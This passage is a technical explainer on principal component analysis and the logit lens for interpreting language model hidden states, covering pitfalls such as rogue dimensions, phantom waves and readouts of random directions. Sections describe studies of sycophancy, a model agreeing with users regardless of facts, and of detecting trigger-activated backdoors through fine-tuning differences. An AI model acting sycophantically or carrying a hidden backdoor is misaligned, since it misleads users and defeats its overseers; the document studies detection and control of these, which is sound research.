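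Marks and Tegmark suggest that the earlier layers represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a close association tends to mean that an original statement is true but a negated one is false. If so, only the later layers have a direction that represents truth. A researcher who looked at only one layer and only the original statements could not have distinguished association from truth.

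Marks and Tegmark also tested whether such directions affect the model's answers, but they computed the direction from averages instead of PCA. They subtracted the mean hidden state of false statements about cities from that of true ones, then added the difference to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answers 77 percent of the way from those for false statements to those for true ones. A direction from logistic regression, a standard trained classifier, moved them only 13 percent of the way.

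However, the mean difference between texts with likely and unlikely last words reached 70 percent, even though most of these texts made no claim that could be true or false. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result. It suggests that a direction can have a large effect on answers about truth without representing truth, or at least not truth alone.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later studied how such directions arise. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, so telling them apart helps the model predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a direction. Experiments with pretrained language models were consistent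 with this explanation.

### Reading vectors from paired prompts

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied PCA to the differences between hidden states. For a concept such as truthfulness, they put question-and-answer pairs into a template that ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" and saved the hidden state of the last token. They grouped these hidden states into pairs, usually 5 to 128 of them, subtracted one state in each pair from the other, normalised the differences, and ran PCA on the results. They call the first component the reading vector. Projecting a new hidden state onto it gives a score for the concept.

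Random pairs often worked well enough. Random pairing does not remove other kinds of variation, so it probably worked mainly because the template made the requested concept vary strongly at the last token. For behaviours such as honesty, the two prompts in a pair contain the same text, but one tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest person. Subtracting in the same order every time would give all the differences a shared shift, so Zou and colleagues alternate the order.

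They tested reading vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The answer the model gave the highest probability was correct for 30 to 36 percent of questions, depending on the size of the Llama 2 chat model. Asking the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer gave an accuracy of 32 to 59 percent, and the reading vectors gave 50 to 70 percent. However, one of the three reading vectors for the 13-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than asking for ratings.

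Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often gave answers that contradicted their own internal concept of truth. That is a strong claim to base on accuracy alone, because a direction that tracks how plausible or widely accepted an answer is might also score well. They class such results as evidence of correlation and recommend changing the hidden states to get stronger evidence. They also used a small labelled set to choose the sign and the layer, so the method isn't entirely free of labels.

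Accuracy also depended on which token's hidden state the researchers used. With the last token, the 7-billion-parameter model's reading vector scored 54 percent on TruthfulQA, but this fell to 38 percent when they added a misleading hint to the prompt. With the second token of the word "truthfulness", it scored 52 percent with or without the hint. The last token's hidden state presumably also carries information about the answer the model is about to give, which the hint could influence.

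PCA on differences remained common after this. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls the procedure foundational and gives the same calculation. Other researchers use PCA more cautiously. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) applies PCA at four layers of a small Gemma 3 model, but only to draw plots, and computes no clustering statistics from the components.

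### When the largest variation is something else

A coordinate with very large values can dominate the first component, as the third coordinate did in the toy example. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied such rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and three other models of similar size. One to five of the 768 coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between hidden states in later layers. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

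Centring removes the large averages of rogue dimensions but not their disproportionately high variance, so they can still affect PCA. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. To test how much the model relies on them, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the output by KL divergence. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the output most.

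Their remedy is to standardise the data by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. In the toy example, the third coordinate shrinks from ±30 to ±1, and the contrast between Berlin and Paris becomes the first component, with 67 percent of the variance. However, standardising also gives a coordinate that is almost all noise as much weight as any other. The resulting components are in rescaled coordinates, so they have to be converted back before they can be compared with the vectors in W_U.

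Another option is to divide each hidden state by its length. *Falsehood and Impossibility* does this at one layer to check whether the first component merely tracks length. Dividing by length would not help in the toy example, because all four hidden states are equally long.

Neither kind of rescaling removes variation that comes from the choice of texts. When Marks and Tegmark took hidden states at the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers clustered by whether they contained the word "eighty". The researchers also restricted the numbers to 51 through 99, because with smaller numbers the top components mainly reflected the size of the numbers. Such restrictions make a component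 easier to interpret, but the component then describes a narrower set of texts.

Earlier context can also produce misleading patterns. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) gave a language model text containing a hidden variable with eight values arranged in a ring. The model's average hidden states for the eight values formed a circle in the first two components. The circle could have come from the model's memory of previous values, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the text before the variable first changed, and the circle disappeared.

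The ring still existed, with the eight states in the correct order, but in directions with less variance. The researchers attribute this to the variable's minor role, since each token provided only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about it and most of the residual stream represented ordinary features of language. The plot of the first two components had therefore been misleading twice, first because it showed a circle that was at least partly memory and then because it didn't show the real one. Finding the real ring required knowing what to look for, which researchers usually don't know when they use PCA.

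### Arches and waves

PCA also produces regular shapes from data that merely change gradually. Suppose we collect hidden states for the years 1900 to 2000, and neighbouring years have similar hidden states. The scores on the first component will typically run from one extreme to the other like half a cosine wave. The scores on the second will complete a full wave, those on the third one and a half waves, and so on.

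This happens because patterns that vary slowly account for most of the variance in smooth data, and each new component has to be perpendicular to the slower ones before it. If the first score is cos θ and the second is cos 2θ, then the second equals 2 cos²θ − 1, so plotting one against the other gives an arch or horseshoe. The middle years will seem special because they lie at the bend.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* shows that such waves appear even when nothing in the data oscillates. Either smoothness or small shifts in time can produce them. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* and conclude that very different processes can lead to similar components, since many different datasets are smooth.

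The effect of shifts is easy to derive. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same signal z(t), but each with its own strength a and a small delay or advance τ. For small τ, the response of one neuron is approximately

a z(t + τ) ≈ a z(t) + a τ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate at which the signal changes. There is only one signal, but because τ differs between neurons, PCA finds a second component that looks like z′. Something similar could happen with a language model if some coordinates of the hidden state responded to a phrase a token or two later than others.

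Random walks have the same problem. If each vector is the previous one plus a random step in a space with many dimensions, the first three components are waves that explain about 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance. The residual stream is also a running sum, so a plot of one token's hidden states across all layers could form an arch that bends halfway through, even if the updates were unrelated.

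*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to models' behaviour during training and gives the same warning about turning points. It treats the turning points in its plots as meaningful only because the models' error on unfamiliar data followed a matching trend.

Some waves reflect real structure. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why the months form a circle in the representations of language models. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. It is good evidence that a model represents neighbouring months as similar, but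 weaker evidence that the model uses angles on the circle to calculate with dates, since the circle would appear without such calculations.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists the signs of phantom waves: each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. In the paper's small model of atomic nuclei, the first two components of the vectors for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain this pattern, because it alternates with each added proton.

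Researchers can also run PCA on random data that are as smooth as the real data and check whether the same waves appear. This comparison helps only with shapes that smoothness alone doesn't produce. For a circle of months or an arch of years, real and random data may look alike, so researchers need evidence from outside PCA.

### Perpendicular axes for overlapping concepts

Principal components are always perpendicular, but the directions a model uses for two concepts need not be. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of two vectors. The first is (2, 1) if the text is formal and (−2, −1) if it is informal. The second is (1, 2) if the text is technical and (−1, −2) if it isn't. The two directions are only 37 degrees apart. The four possible hidden states are (3, 3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −3), which we assume are equally common.

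PCA gives (0.71, 0.71) as the first component, which explains 90 percent of the variance, and (0.71, −0.71) as the second. The first separates formal technical texts from informal non-technical ones, and the second separates formal non-technical texts from informal technical ones. Neither component is the direction for formality or for technical content. Someone who labelled the first component by reading its most extreme texts would probably come up with a single concept, such as academic style, that the hidden states don't represent separately.

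Curved structure causes a related error. Dyer and Kording give the example of a single line drawn in the shape of a dinosaur. The data have only one underlying dimension, the position along the line, but PCA gives two components and neither follows the line. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* describes the expressive power of linear features like PCA's as very limited.

Independent component analysis drops the requirement that the axes be perpendicular and looks for directions that vary independently. It could recover the formal and technical directions above, but not from data that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution in every direction, because such data contain no information about which axes are independent.

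More flexible methods can also produce false positives. Dyer and Kording mention jPCA, a variant that looks for rotating patterns and can find them where there are none. If labels are available, taking the difference between the two groups' means avoids the search for axes. But this difference also reflects every other way the groups differ, so the examples still have to be well matched.

### Components that fail on new data

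Even if all these checks succeed, the components describe only the texts used to compute them. If every prompt in the toy example had been about Germany, the difference between Berlin and Paris would not have appeared as a component. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters when researchers use the top components to explain what a model does.

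Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. They simplified the vectors that the second attention layer uses for this search, keeping only their projections onto the top directions from a singular value decomposition. They then compared the simplified model with the original.

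On sequences with familiar bracket structures, a simplified model that kept only four of 32 dimensions matched almost 100 percent of the original model's predictions. By the usual standards, those four dimensions would count as a complete explanation. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Even with eight dimensions, it got some unfamiliar cases wrong that the original got right. The model needed the discarded directions for the new sequences, although they had contributed almost nothing on the familiar ones.

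Friedman and colleagues also simplified the attention layer by making it attend only to the single highest-scoring bracket, a change that doesn't depend on any sample of texts. On brackets nested more deeply than those in the training data, this version slightly outperformed the original, so an explanation based on it would have erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating the model.

Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They tested the models on deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, and smaller where many local clues point to the same character.

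Testing a simplified model on unfamiliar inputs can reveal such failures, but only for the kinds of input that someone thought to include. Collecting hidden states from a wider range of texts also helps preserve rare directions, but it brings back the differences in topic, length and format that the narrow datasets were meant to exclude.

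## How principal components are read as words

PCA produces directions without labels. The logit lens can attach words to them because the unembedding matrix, W_U, can score every token against any vector of the right dimension, including a principal component. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the words.

### The procedure

1. Collect hidden states from one layer, centre them and compute the principal components.
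2. Multiply each coordinate of a component by the matching gain from the final normalisation.
3. Multiply the result by W_U, which gives one score per token.
4. List the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens.
5. Propose a label for the contrast between the two lists, and check it against the texts that score highest and lowest on the component.

Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, researchers have to read it in both directions. Reversing a component flips the sign of every token's score, so the lowest-scoring tokens in step 4 are the readout for the reversed component.

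In the toy example from the previous section, two prompts had the answer "Berlin" and two had "Paris", and one prompt of each kind was a question. The vocabulary has the vectors (2, 0, 0) for "Berlin", (0, 2, 0) for "Paris" and (1, 1, 0) for "city". With all gains equal to 1, the three components get these scores:

| Component | Explained variance | Berlin | Paris | city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 99.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
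| (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0.2% | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second component, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has "Berlin" at one end and "Paris" at the other. The Berlin prompts also score high on it and the Paris prompts score low, so the words and the prompts suggest the same label.

The first component gets a score of zero for every token, although it explains nearly all the variance. The lens can therefore fail to read the largest component. In a real model the scores would be small instead of exactly zero, and a program would still print a list of top tokens, which might be unrelated to the difference between questions and statements. Only the comparison with the texts would give the right label here.

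The third component has high scores, but they are the same for every token. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) removes the shared part by subtracting the average token vector from every row of W_U. The average here is (1, 1, 0), and after the subtraction the third component also scores zero for every token.

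### Reading a direction instead of a hidden state

A hidden state is a vector the model computes at one position, and its readout is a prediction of the next token. A principal component is a direction in which hidden states differ, so its readout lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall when a hidden state moves in that direction.

Suppose a hidden state h moves a small step ε along a component v, and the divisor r in the final normalisation stays the same. Writing γ for the gains and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the logits change by

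(ε / r) W_U (γ ⊙ v)

The factor ε / r is the same for all tokens, so it doesn't affect their order. Any offset in the normalisation or bias in W_U is the same before and after the step, so it cancels. Researchers should therefore leave both out when they read a component, because otherwise the tokens that the offset favours can appear at both ends of the component.

The gains can change how a component ranks words. If all gains are 1, the component (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives "Berlin" a score of 1.6, "city" 1.4 and "Paris" 1.2. If the first gain is 0.5, the scores become 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and "Paris" moves from last place to first. Multiplying the gains into W_U once, before reading any components, avoids leaving them out.

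Published formulas differ on whether to center and scale a direction before multiplying it by W_U. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, read the vectors that single neurons in feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. They subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates (as LayerNorm does), multiply by the gains and then by W_U, and list the sixteen highest-scoring and sixteen lowest-scoring tokens. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives a formula for such directions that multiplies by W_U alone.

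Turning the scores into probabilities is misleading, as it is for the output of a single block, because the normalisation removes the vector's length. To see the size of the effect, one can add a typical score along the component to the mean hidden state, or subtract it. In the toy example this gives (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and the lens gives "Berlin" a probability of 69 percent for the first and 8 percent for the second.

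### Components of sycophancy in three models

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the procedure to interpret components related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. The study covered chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), and used 200 pairs of prompts built from multiple-choice questions.

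Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)". In the honest prompt, option A is the answer the model gives when no user states an opinion, and the user favours a different option. In the sycophantic prompt, the researchers reordered the options so that A is the one the user favours. They saved the hidden state just before the closing parenthesis and subtracted the honest state from the sycophantic one. They then centred the 200 differences and ran PCA on them.

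To choose a layer and a number of components, Chen and colleagues measured what share of a hidden state's squared length lay within the components. They picked the setting in which this share best separated honest from sycophantic prompts:

| Model | Layer | Components kept | Separation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25 of 28 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 | 25 of 32 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 | 20 of 42 | 150 | 0.83 |

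The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen honest prompt has a higher share than a randomly chosen sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance level. The researchers measured it on the same 200 pairs they used for PCA, so it could be lower on new prompts. Because 200 centred differences can vary in at most 199 directions, 100 components are about half of the most PCA could find, and 150 are about three quarters.

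Chen and colleagues then multiplied the first ten components by W_U in both signs, without the final normalisation. An appendix pools representative tokens from the ten components of each model. Some of them are:

| Model | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | legitimate, arguably, professional, sunny, breezy | MockMvc, RegressionTest, discouraging, toxicity |
| Llama 3.1 | reasoning, rationale, formally, everything, both | .DropDown, .Serial, alone, only, solely |
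| Qwen2.5 | explains, fact, false, only, alone | indeed, truly, correct, sure, Seems |

They conclude that the positive directions consistently encode analytical words, while the negative ones mix words of agreement with rare tokens from code that have no clear connection to sycophancy. They think this mixture helps explain why their method for controlling sycophancy works better when it also rescales the part of the hidden state outside the components.

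The lists are less consistent than this summary suggests. Words of agreement appear only for Qwen2.5. "Only" and "alone" are at the negative end in Llama 3.1 but at the positive end in Qwen2.5. "Sunny" and "breezy" do not seem analytical.

The meaning of "positive" is also unclear. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, and the paper's formulas add no rule for choosing it. If each of the ten components had an analytical end and the software chose signs at random, the chance of all ten analytical ends being positive would be 1 in 1,024. Pooling the components and showing representative tokens can also make the columns look more orderly than the separate lists. Showing both ends of each component would let readers judge whether any single component contrasts analysis with agreement.

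A more basic problem is that centring removes the shift that all pairs share, as in the toy example with paired prompts. Here, that is the shift from honest to sycophantic. The components therefore describe how the pairs differ from one another, which could include the topic of the question or the wording of the options.

PCA can still find the sycophancy direction if the shift is stronger in some pairs than in others. For example, centring the differences (2, −2, 0) and (4, −4, 0) gives (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which lie along that direction. But the two ends of the component then represent weaker and stronger shifts than average, so it would be wrong to label them "honest" and "sycophantic".

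The control method multiplies the part of a hidden state that lies along the components by β² and the rest by β. As Chen and colleagues raised β from 0.5 to 1.8, honest answers generally became more common and sycophantic ones less common, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between β and honesty. This is evidence that the method affects sycophancy, but it provides little support for the labels, because the method rescales all 100 or 150 components together and would do the same if any of their signs were reversed.

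### Reading the mean difference

An alternative is to read the mean, the vector that centring removes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this to find out what a model had learned in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, through the model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions.

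The researchers read these averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, then records the model's output. For a model trained to love cats, the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The sign needs no interpretation here, because the researchers always subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.

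The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model, given a description of the fine-tuning, judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant. At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80 percent of the Patchscope tokens were relevant. The logit lens gave weaker results.

Minder and colleagues also gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, along with text that the fine-tuned model wrote when they added the average difference to its hidden states. With at most five queries to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. An agent without this information did so in 39 percent, even with 50 queries. Since the first agent had sample text as well as the readings, the gap doesn't measure the value of the readings alone.

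The readings are this clear partly because the training data were narrow. If every training text is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by shifting all its hidden states towards cake, and the shift remains when the model processes text on other subjects. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general aim. Broad training for chat left little or no readable trace.

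A mean difference is useful when all the examples share a single change, while PCA is useful when they differ in several independent ways. For paired prompts, such as those on sycophancy, it would make sense to read the mean difference first and then the principal components of what remains after subtracting it. The mean still includes everything that consistently differs within the pairs. In the sycophancy prompts, the forced answer agrees with the user exactly when it departs from the model's own choice, so the mean can't separate agreement with the user from departure from that choice.

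### Starting from the logits

Ordinary PCA ranks directions by variance without using W_U, so the first component can be unreadable. An alternative is to apply the lens to every hidden state first and then run PCA on the resulting logits.

The four toy hidden states have the same length, so the normalisation divides them all by the same number and we can ignore it. The logits for "Berlin", "Paris" and "city" are 6, 2 and 4 for both Berlin prompts, and 2, 6 and 4 for both Paris prompts. The logits don't differ between questions and statements, so the contrast between the cities explains 100 percent of their variance.

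In general, if C is the covariance table of the normalised hidden states, with the gains included, the covariance table of the logits is

W_U C W_Uᵀ

Each direction's variance is now weighted by the square of how much W_U stretches that direction. The covariance table for 128,000 tokens would have about 16 billion entries, but PCA can get the same components from a table of dot products between pairs of texts, which has only a million entries for 1,000 texts.

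PCA on logits misses anything that W_U maps to zero, even if later layers would have used it. It also gives every token equal weight, so a direction that slightly changes the logits of thousands of rare tokens can rank above one that determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no".

### W_U as a dictionary

Researchers can also leave out the hidden states and decompose W_U itself. With the singular value decomposition introduced for PCA,

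W_U = σ_1 a_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v_i is a direction in the space of hidden states, a_i holds one score per token, and σ_i gives how strongly the logits respond to v_i. Together they work like a dictionary that pairs each direction with a list of tokens. If W_U is centred over the vocabulary, σ_i² also measures the spread of the token vectors along v_i.

In the toy vocabulary, the strongest direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0), with a singular value of 2.45. It raises all three tokens equally, so it has no effect on the prediction. The contrast between Berlin and Paris is second, with a singular value of 2, and the format direction has a singular value of 0. Centring W_U removes the first direction and leaves only the contrast between the cities.

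In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed W_U in three models and listed the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the list for the first direction contained punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the", and later lists contained software terms, Chinese characters or numbers. One list for Gemma 2 2B contained adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably", and several for Qwen2.5 1.5B contained Korean characters.

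The most tightly grouped tokens in Gemma were English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s that looks like an f. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data included many digitised old books. That may be right, but rare tokens could also have similar vectors because training did little to separate them. Miyashita also reads only one end of each direction, and the choice of end is arbitrary because singular vectors, like principal components, have no fixed sign. The analysis uses neither centring nor gains.

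A decomposition of W_U describes the contrasts that the output step can make. Which of them matter for a given set of texts depends on the hidden states, so this dictionary is more useful for understanding the readouts of principal components than for replacing them. For a component c, with the gains included, the scores are

W_U c = σ_1 (v_1 · c) a_1 + σ_2 (v_2 · c) a_2 + …

where v_i · c is the projection of c onto v_i. Every readout is therefore a mixture of the dictionary's entries, and entries with large singular values can dominate it.

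### Removing dominant directions before reading

In Miyashita's Qwen model, the first singular value is 135.4 and the second is 22.9. Suppose a principal component has a projection of 0.2 onto the first direction and 0.9 onto the second. Multiplying each projection by its singular value gives their strengths in the readout, 27.1 and 20.6. The first direction therefore influences the list of words more, although it accounts for only 4 percent of the component's squared length and the second accounts for 81 percent.

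The same imbalance affects PCA on logits. If hidden states varied equally along both directions, the first would produce 35 times as much variance in the logits as the second.

Miyashita didn't centre W_U, so some of the first direction's strength may come from the part that all tokens share, which can be removed without losing anything. Oh and colleagues go further and remove the leading 1, 4 or 8 directions of W_U from a vector before reading it, to compare the result with the unfiltered list.

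Filtering can change the list of top tokens almost completely. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares readings of text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) before and after applying a filter called EmbFilter. The top six tokens for a Llama model included "the", "a", "in" and a comma before filtering. The top six after filtering included "activations", "representations" and "viewpoints", but also "ambre" and "sole".

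A list of content words is easier to label but not necessarily more accurate. In the toy example, removing the leading direction of the original W_U eliminates the meaningless shared part, but removing the leading direction of the centred W_U would delete the contrast between Berlin and Paris and leave nothing readable. Removing large principal components from the hidden states carries a similar risk. If a label holds only when a particular number of directions is removed, it probably reflects the filter more than the component.

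### Every direction has top tokens

Any vector gives a ranked list of tokens, so researchers need to know what a meaningless direction would produce. Suppose V = 128,000 tokens have vectors that point in independent random directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, roughly the sizes in Llama 3 8B. We then pick another random direction and find the token vector with the highest cosine similarity to it.

The similarity to any one token averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 1/64. It follows a nearly normal distribution, so the chance of exceeding the average by t standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). We expect about one token above t when V e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln V). The best cosine is therefore about

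√(2 ln V / d) = 4.85 / 64 ≈ 0.08

This approximation is slightly too high, and the average best value is closer to 0.07. The tenth-best token has a cosine of about 0.06. A top token with a cosine of 0.07 is therefore no evidence of anything, but one with 0.3 would be about 19 standard deviations from the average cosine. The best cosine expected by chance rises slightly as more lists are searched. Reading ten components in both signs at 32 layers gives 640 lists, and the same formula gives a best cosine of about 0.09 among them.

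Real token vectors aren't random. Variants such as "cat", "cats" and "Cat" tend to have similar vectors, which makes meaningless lists look more coherent. Suppose one token tops the list for a random direction. A second token whose vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the first's has about an 18 percent chance of being in the top ten, compared with less than 0.01 percent for an unrelated token. At a cosine of 0.88, the average Miyashita found among the top tokens of Gemma's old-spelling direction, the chance is about 61 percent. Several related words may therefore appear in one list only because their vectors in W_U are similar.

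Token vectors also differ in length, which affects the lens's rankings because it ranks tokens by logit rather than by cosine. A token whose vector is 1.5 times as long as the others is about 350 times as likely to reach the usual top score in a random list, so it can appear repeatedly in the readouts of unrelated components. This might explain some of the stray code tokens in the sycophancy study, though confirming it would require checking the lengths of their vectors.

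Reading a few hundred random directions through the same W_U accounts for both effects, but this baseline can be too weak. When Minder and colleagues tested how much their average differences affected a model's predictions, they rejected random vectors as the main baseline because later layers may barely respond to them. They instead used differences between the hidden states of two randomly chosen tokens, because the model itself produces such differences. This baseline would also suit token readouts.

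The strictest comparison is with a model that differs only in what one is looking for. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They compared models with a backdoor to the original model by computing the singular vectors of the weight differences and the averages of the hidden-state differences, then turned both into token readouts. For every backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

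Two results looked like detections but were not. In one, the readouts contained words of refusal. In the other, a method that searches for triggers ranked the right trigger near the top, but it ranked the trigger just as high for a control model without a backdoor. The fine-tuned models had learned to recognise a string common in their training data, and the readout correctly reflected this. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed the mistake, because the tokens were far above chance.

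Even when the tokens are far above chance, the direction may not make the model more likely to output them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many directions of which only a few are active at once. The logit lens converts these directions to tokens in the same way as principal components. For 100 directions in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, they took the top 20 tokens from the logit lens. They amplified each direction while the model ran and measured whether its listed tokens became more probable. They also checked whether the list matched the input tokens that activated the direction most.

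One direction in layer 8 had the top tokens "primary", "Primary" and other variants. It responded strongly to the word "primary" in the input, but amplifying the direction hardly changed the probability of those tokens. When the researchers amplified it strongly while the model was writing, the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A direction in layer 22 had variants of "hair" as its top tokens, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

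In the first half of the layers, a direction's top tokens tended to match the input that activated it, and in the last third they tended to match its effect on the output. Directions in the layers between scored low on both measures, so their top tokens usually described neither.

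## Why the logit lens misreads some layers and some models

Because W_U suits the hidden states of the last layer, the logit lens can give a poor reading of a model that is working perfectly well. Belrose and colleagues describe three causes. Later layers may add a constant that the lens leaves out, the coding may change from layer to layer, and a few rogue dimensions may distort the normalisation. (Early layers can also read poorly because the model hasn't computed the content yet, which is a separate problem.)

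### What later layers add to every text

The lens sets all later updates to zero. Nothing in training makes those updates average zero over many texts, so leaving them out can bias the lens's predictions. If later layers add roughly the same vector every time, W_U comes to depend on that vector, but the lens applies W_U to hidden states that don't yet contain it.

In the toy vocabulary, "Berlin" is (2, 0, 0), "Paris" is (0, 2, 0) and "city" is (1, 1, 0). Suppose that later layers add (0, −4, 0) for every text. A middle-layer state of (3, 5, 0) then becomes (3, 1, 0), and the model gives "Berlin" 69 percent. The lens reads (3, 5, 0) without that addition, so it gives "Paris" 54 percent and "Berlin" only 16. Leaving out the addition would shift the lens's reading of every other text towards "Paris" too.

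Katz and Belinkov noticed possible sources of such constants in GPT-2. Some feed-forward neurons were active on every text they looked at. In each layer, the lens decoded at least one of these neurons as function words, such as "the" and "of", which could not have been correct continuations of the prompts. The neurons' output vectors were exceptionally long, and Katz and Belinkov suggest that they act as a kind of fixed bias. They drew this from browsing examples, so it is more a hypothesis than a measurement.

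When Belrose and colleagues removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only the loss of the first did serious damage. But the logit lens removes all the later layers at once, and the constants those layers would have added can add up.

### Representational drift

The directions themselves can also change with depth, and a small change per layer is enough to cause a misreading. Suppose that each layer rotates the plane of "Berlin" and "Paris" by 9 degrees, and that the directions match W_U only at the output. The state (3, 1, 0) lies about 18 degrees from the "Berlin" direction, and the lens returns "Paris" once that angle exceeds 45 degrees. Three layers before the output, the same content is rotated by 27 degrees, which puts it slightly past 45 degrees, so the lens returns "Paris" instead of "Berlin".

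Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in Pythia 12B by computing the covariance matrix of the hidden states at every layer, treating each matrix as one long vector, and taking the cosine similarity between pairs of them. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. After these were removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, the layer W_U is suited to.

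A change in covariance doesn't prove that old content has moved to new directions, because layers also add new content. A second result strengthens the case for drift. The tuned lens has a separately trained correction for each layer, and each correction was also tested on the other layers. Corrections transferred well between neighbouring layers, and they generally did worse the less similar the two layers' covariance tables were. The rank correlation between similarity and the drop in performance was −0.78.

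Drift also occurs in models designed to be readable. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a transformer from units that each detect a nameable condition. In the middle layers, the units' contributions to the residual stream were still illegible when read through W_U. With a correction for each layer, the content behind a completion became visible several layers earlier than with the plain lens.

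### Rogue dimensions

The final normalisation divides every coordinate by the same number, which depends on all of them, so one huge coordinate can shrink the rest. Changing the toy state from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 30) raises this number, the root mean square, from 1.83 to 17.42. The logit of "Berlin" falls from 3.29 to 0.34, and its probability from about 69 to 37 percent, although its coordinate is still 3. "City" gets 33 percent and "Paris" 30. Setting the third coordinate's gain to zero wouldn't prevent this, because the model applies the gains after the division.

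The order of the tokens stays the same here only because all three token vectors have a zero in the third coordinate. If the vector for "city" were (1, 1, 0.1), "city" would come first with 37 percent, ahead of "Berlin" with 35 percent. For the state (3, 1, 0), the added 0.1 would make no difference.

The logit lens can also overstate confidence. Suppose the third coordinate is large in every final hidden state, and training has compensated by setting the gains of the other two to 10. The lens then amplifies an early state without the large coordinate, such as (1, 2, 0), far too much. Its reading for "Paris" rises from 60 percent to more than 99.9 percent. High confidence in an early layer may therefore mean only that a rogue dimension hasn't appeared yet.

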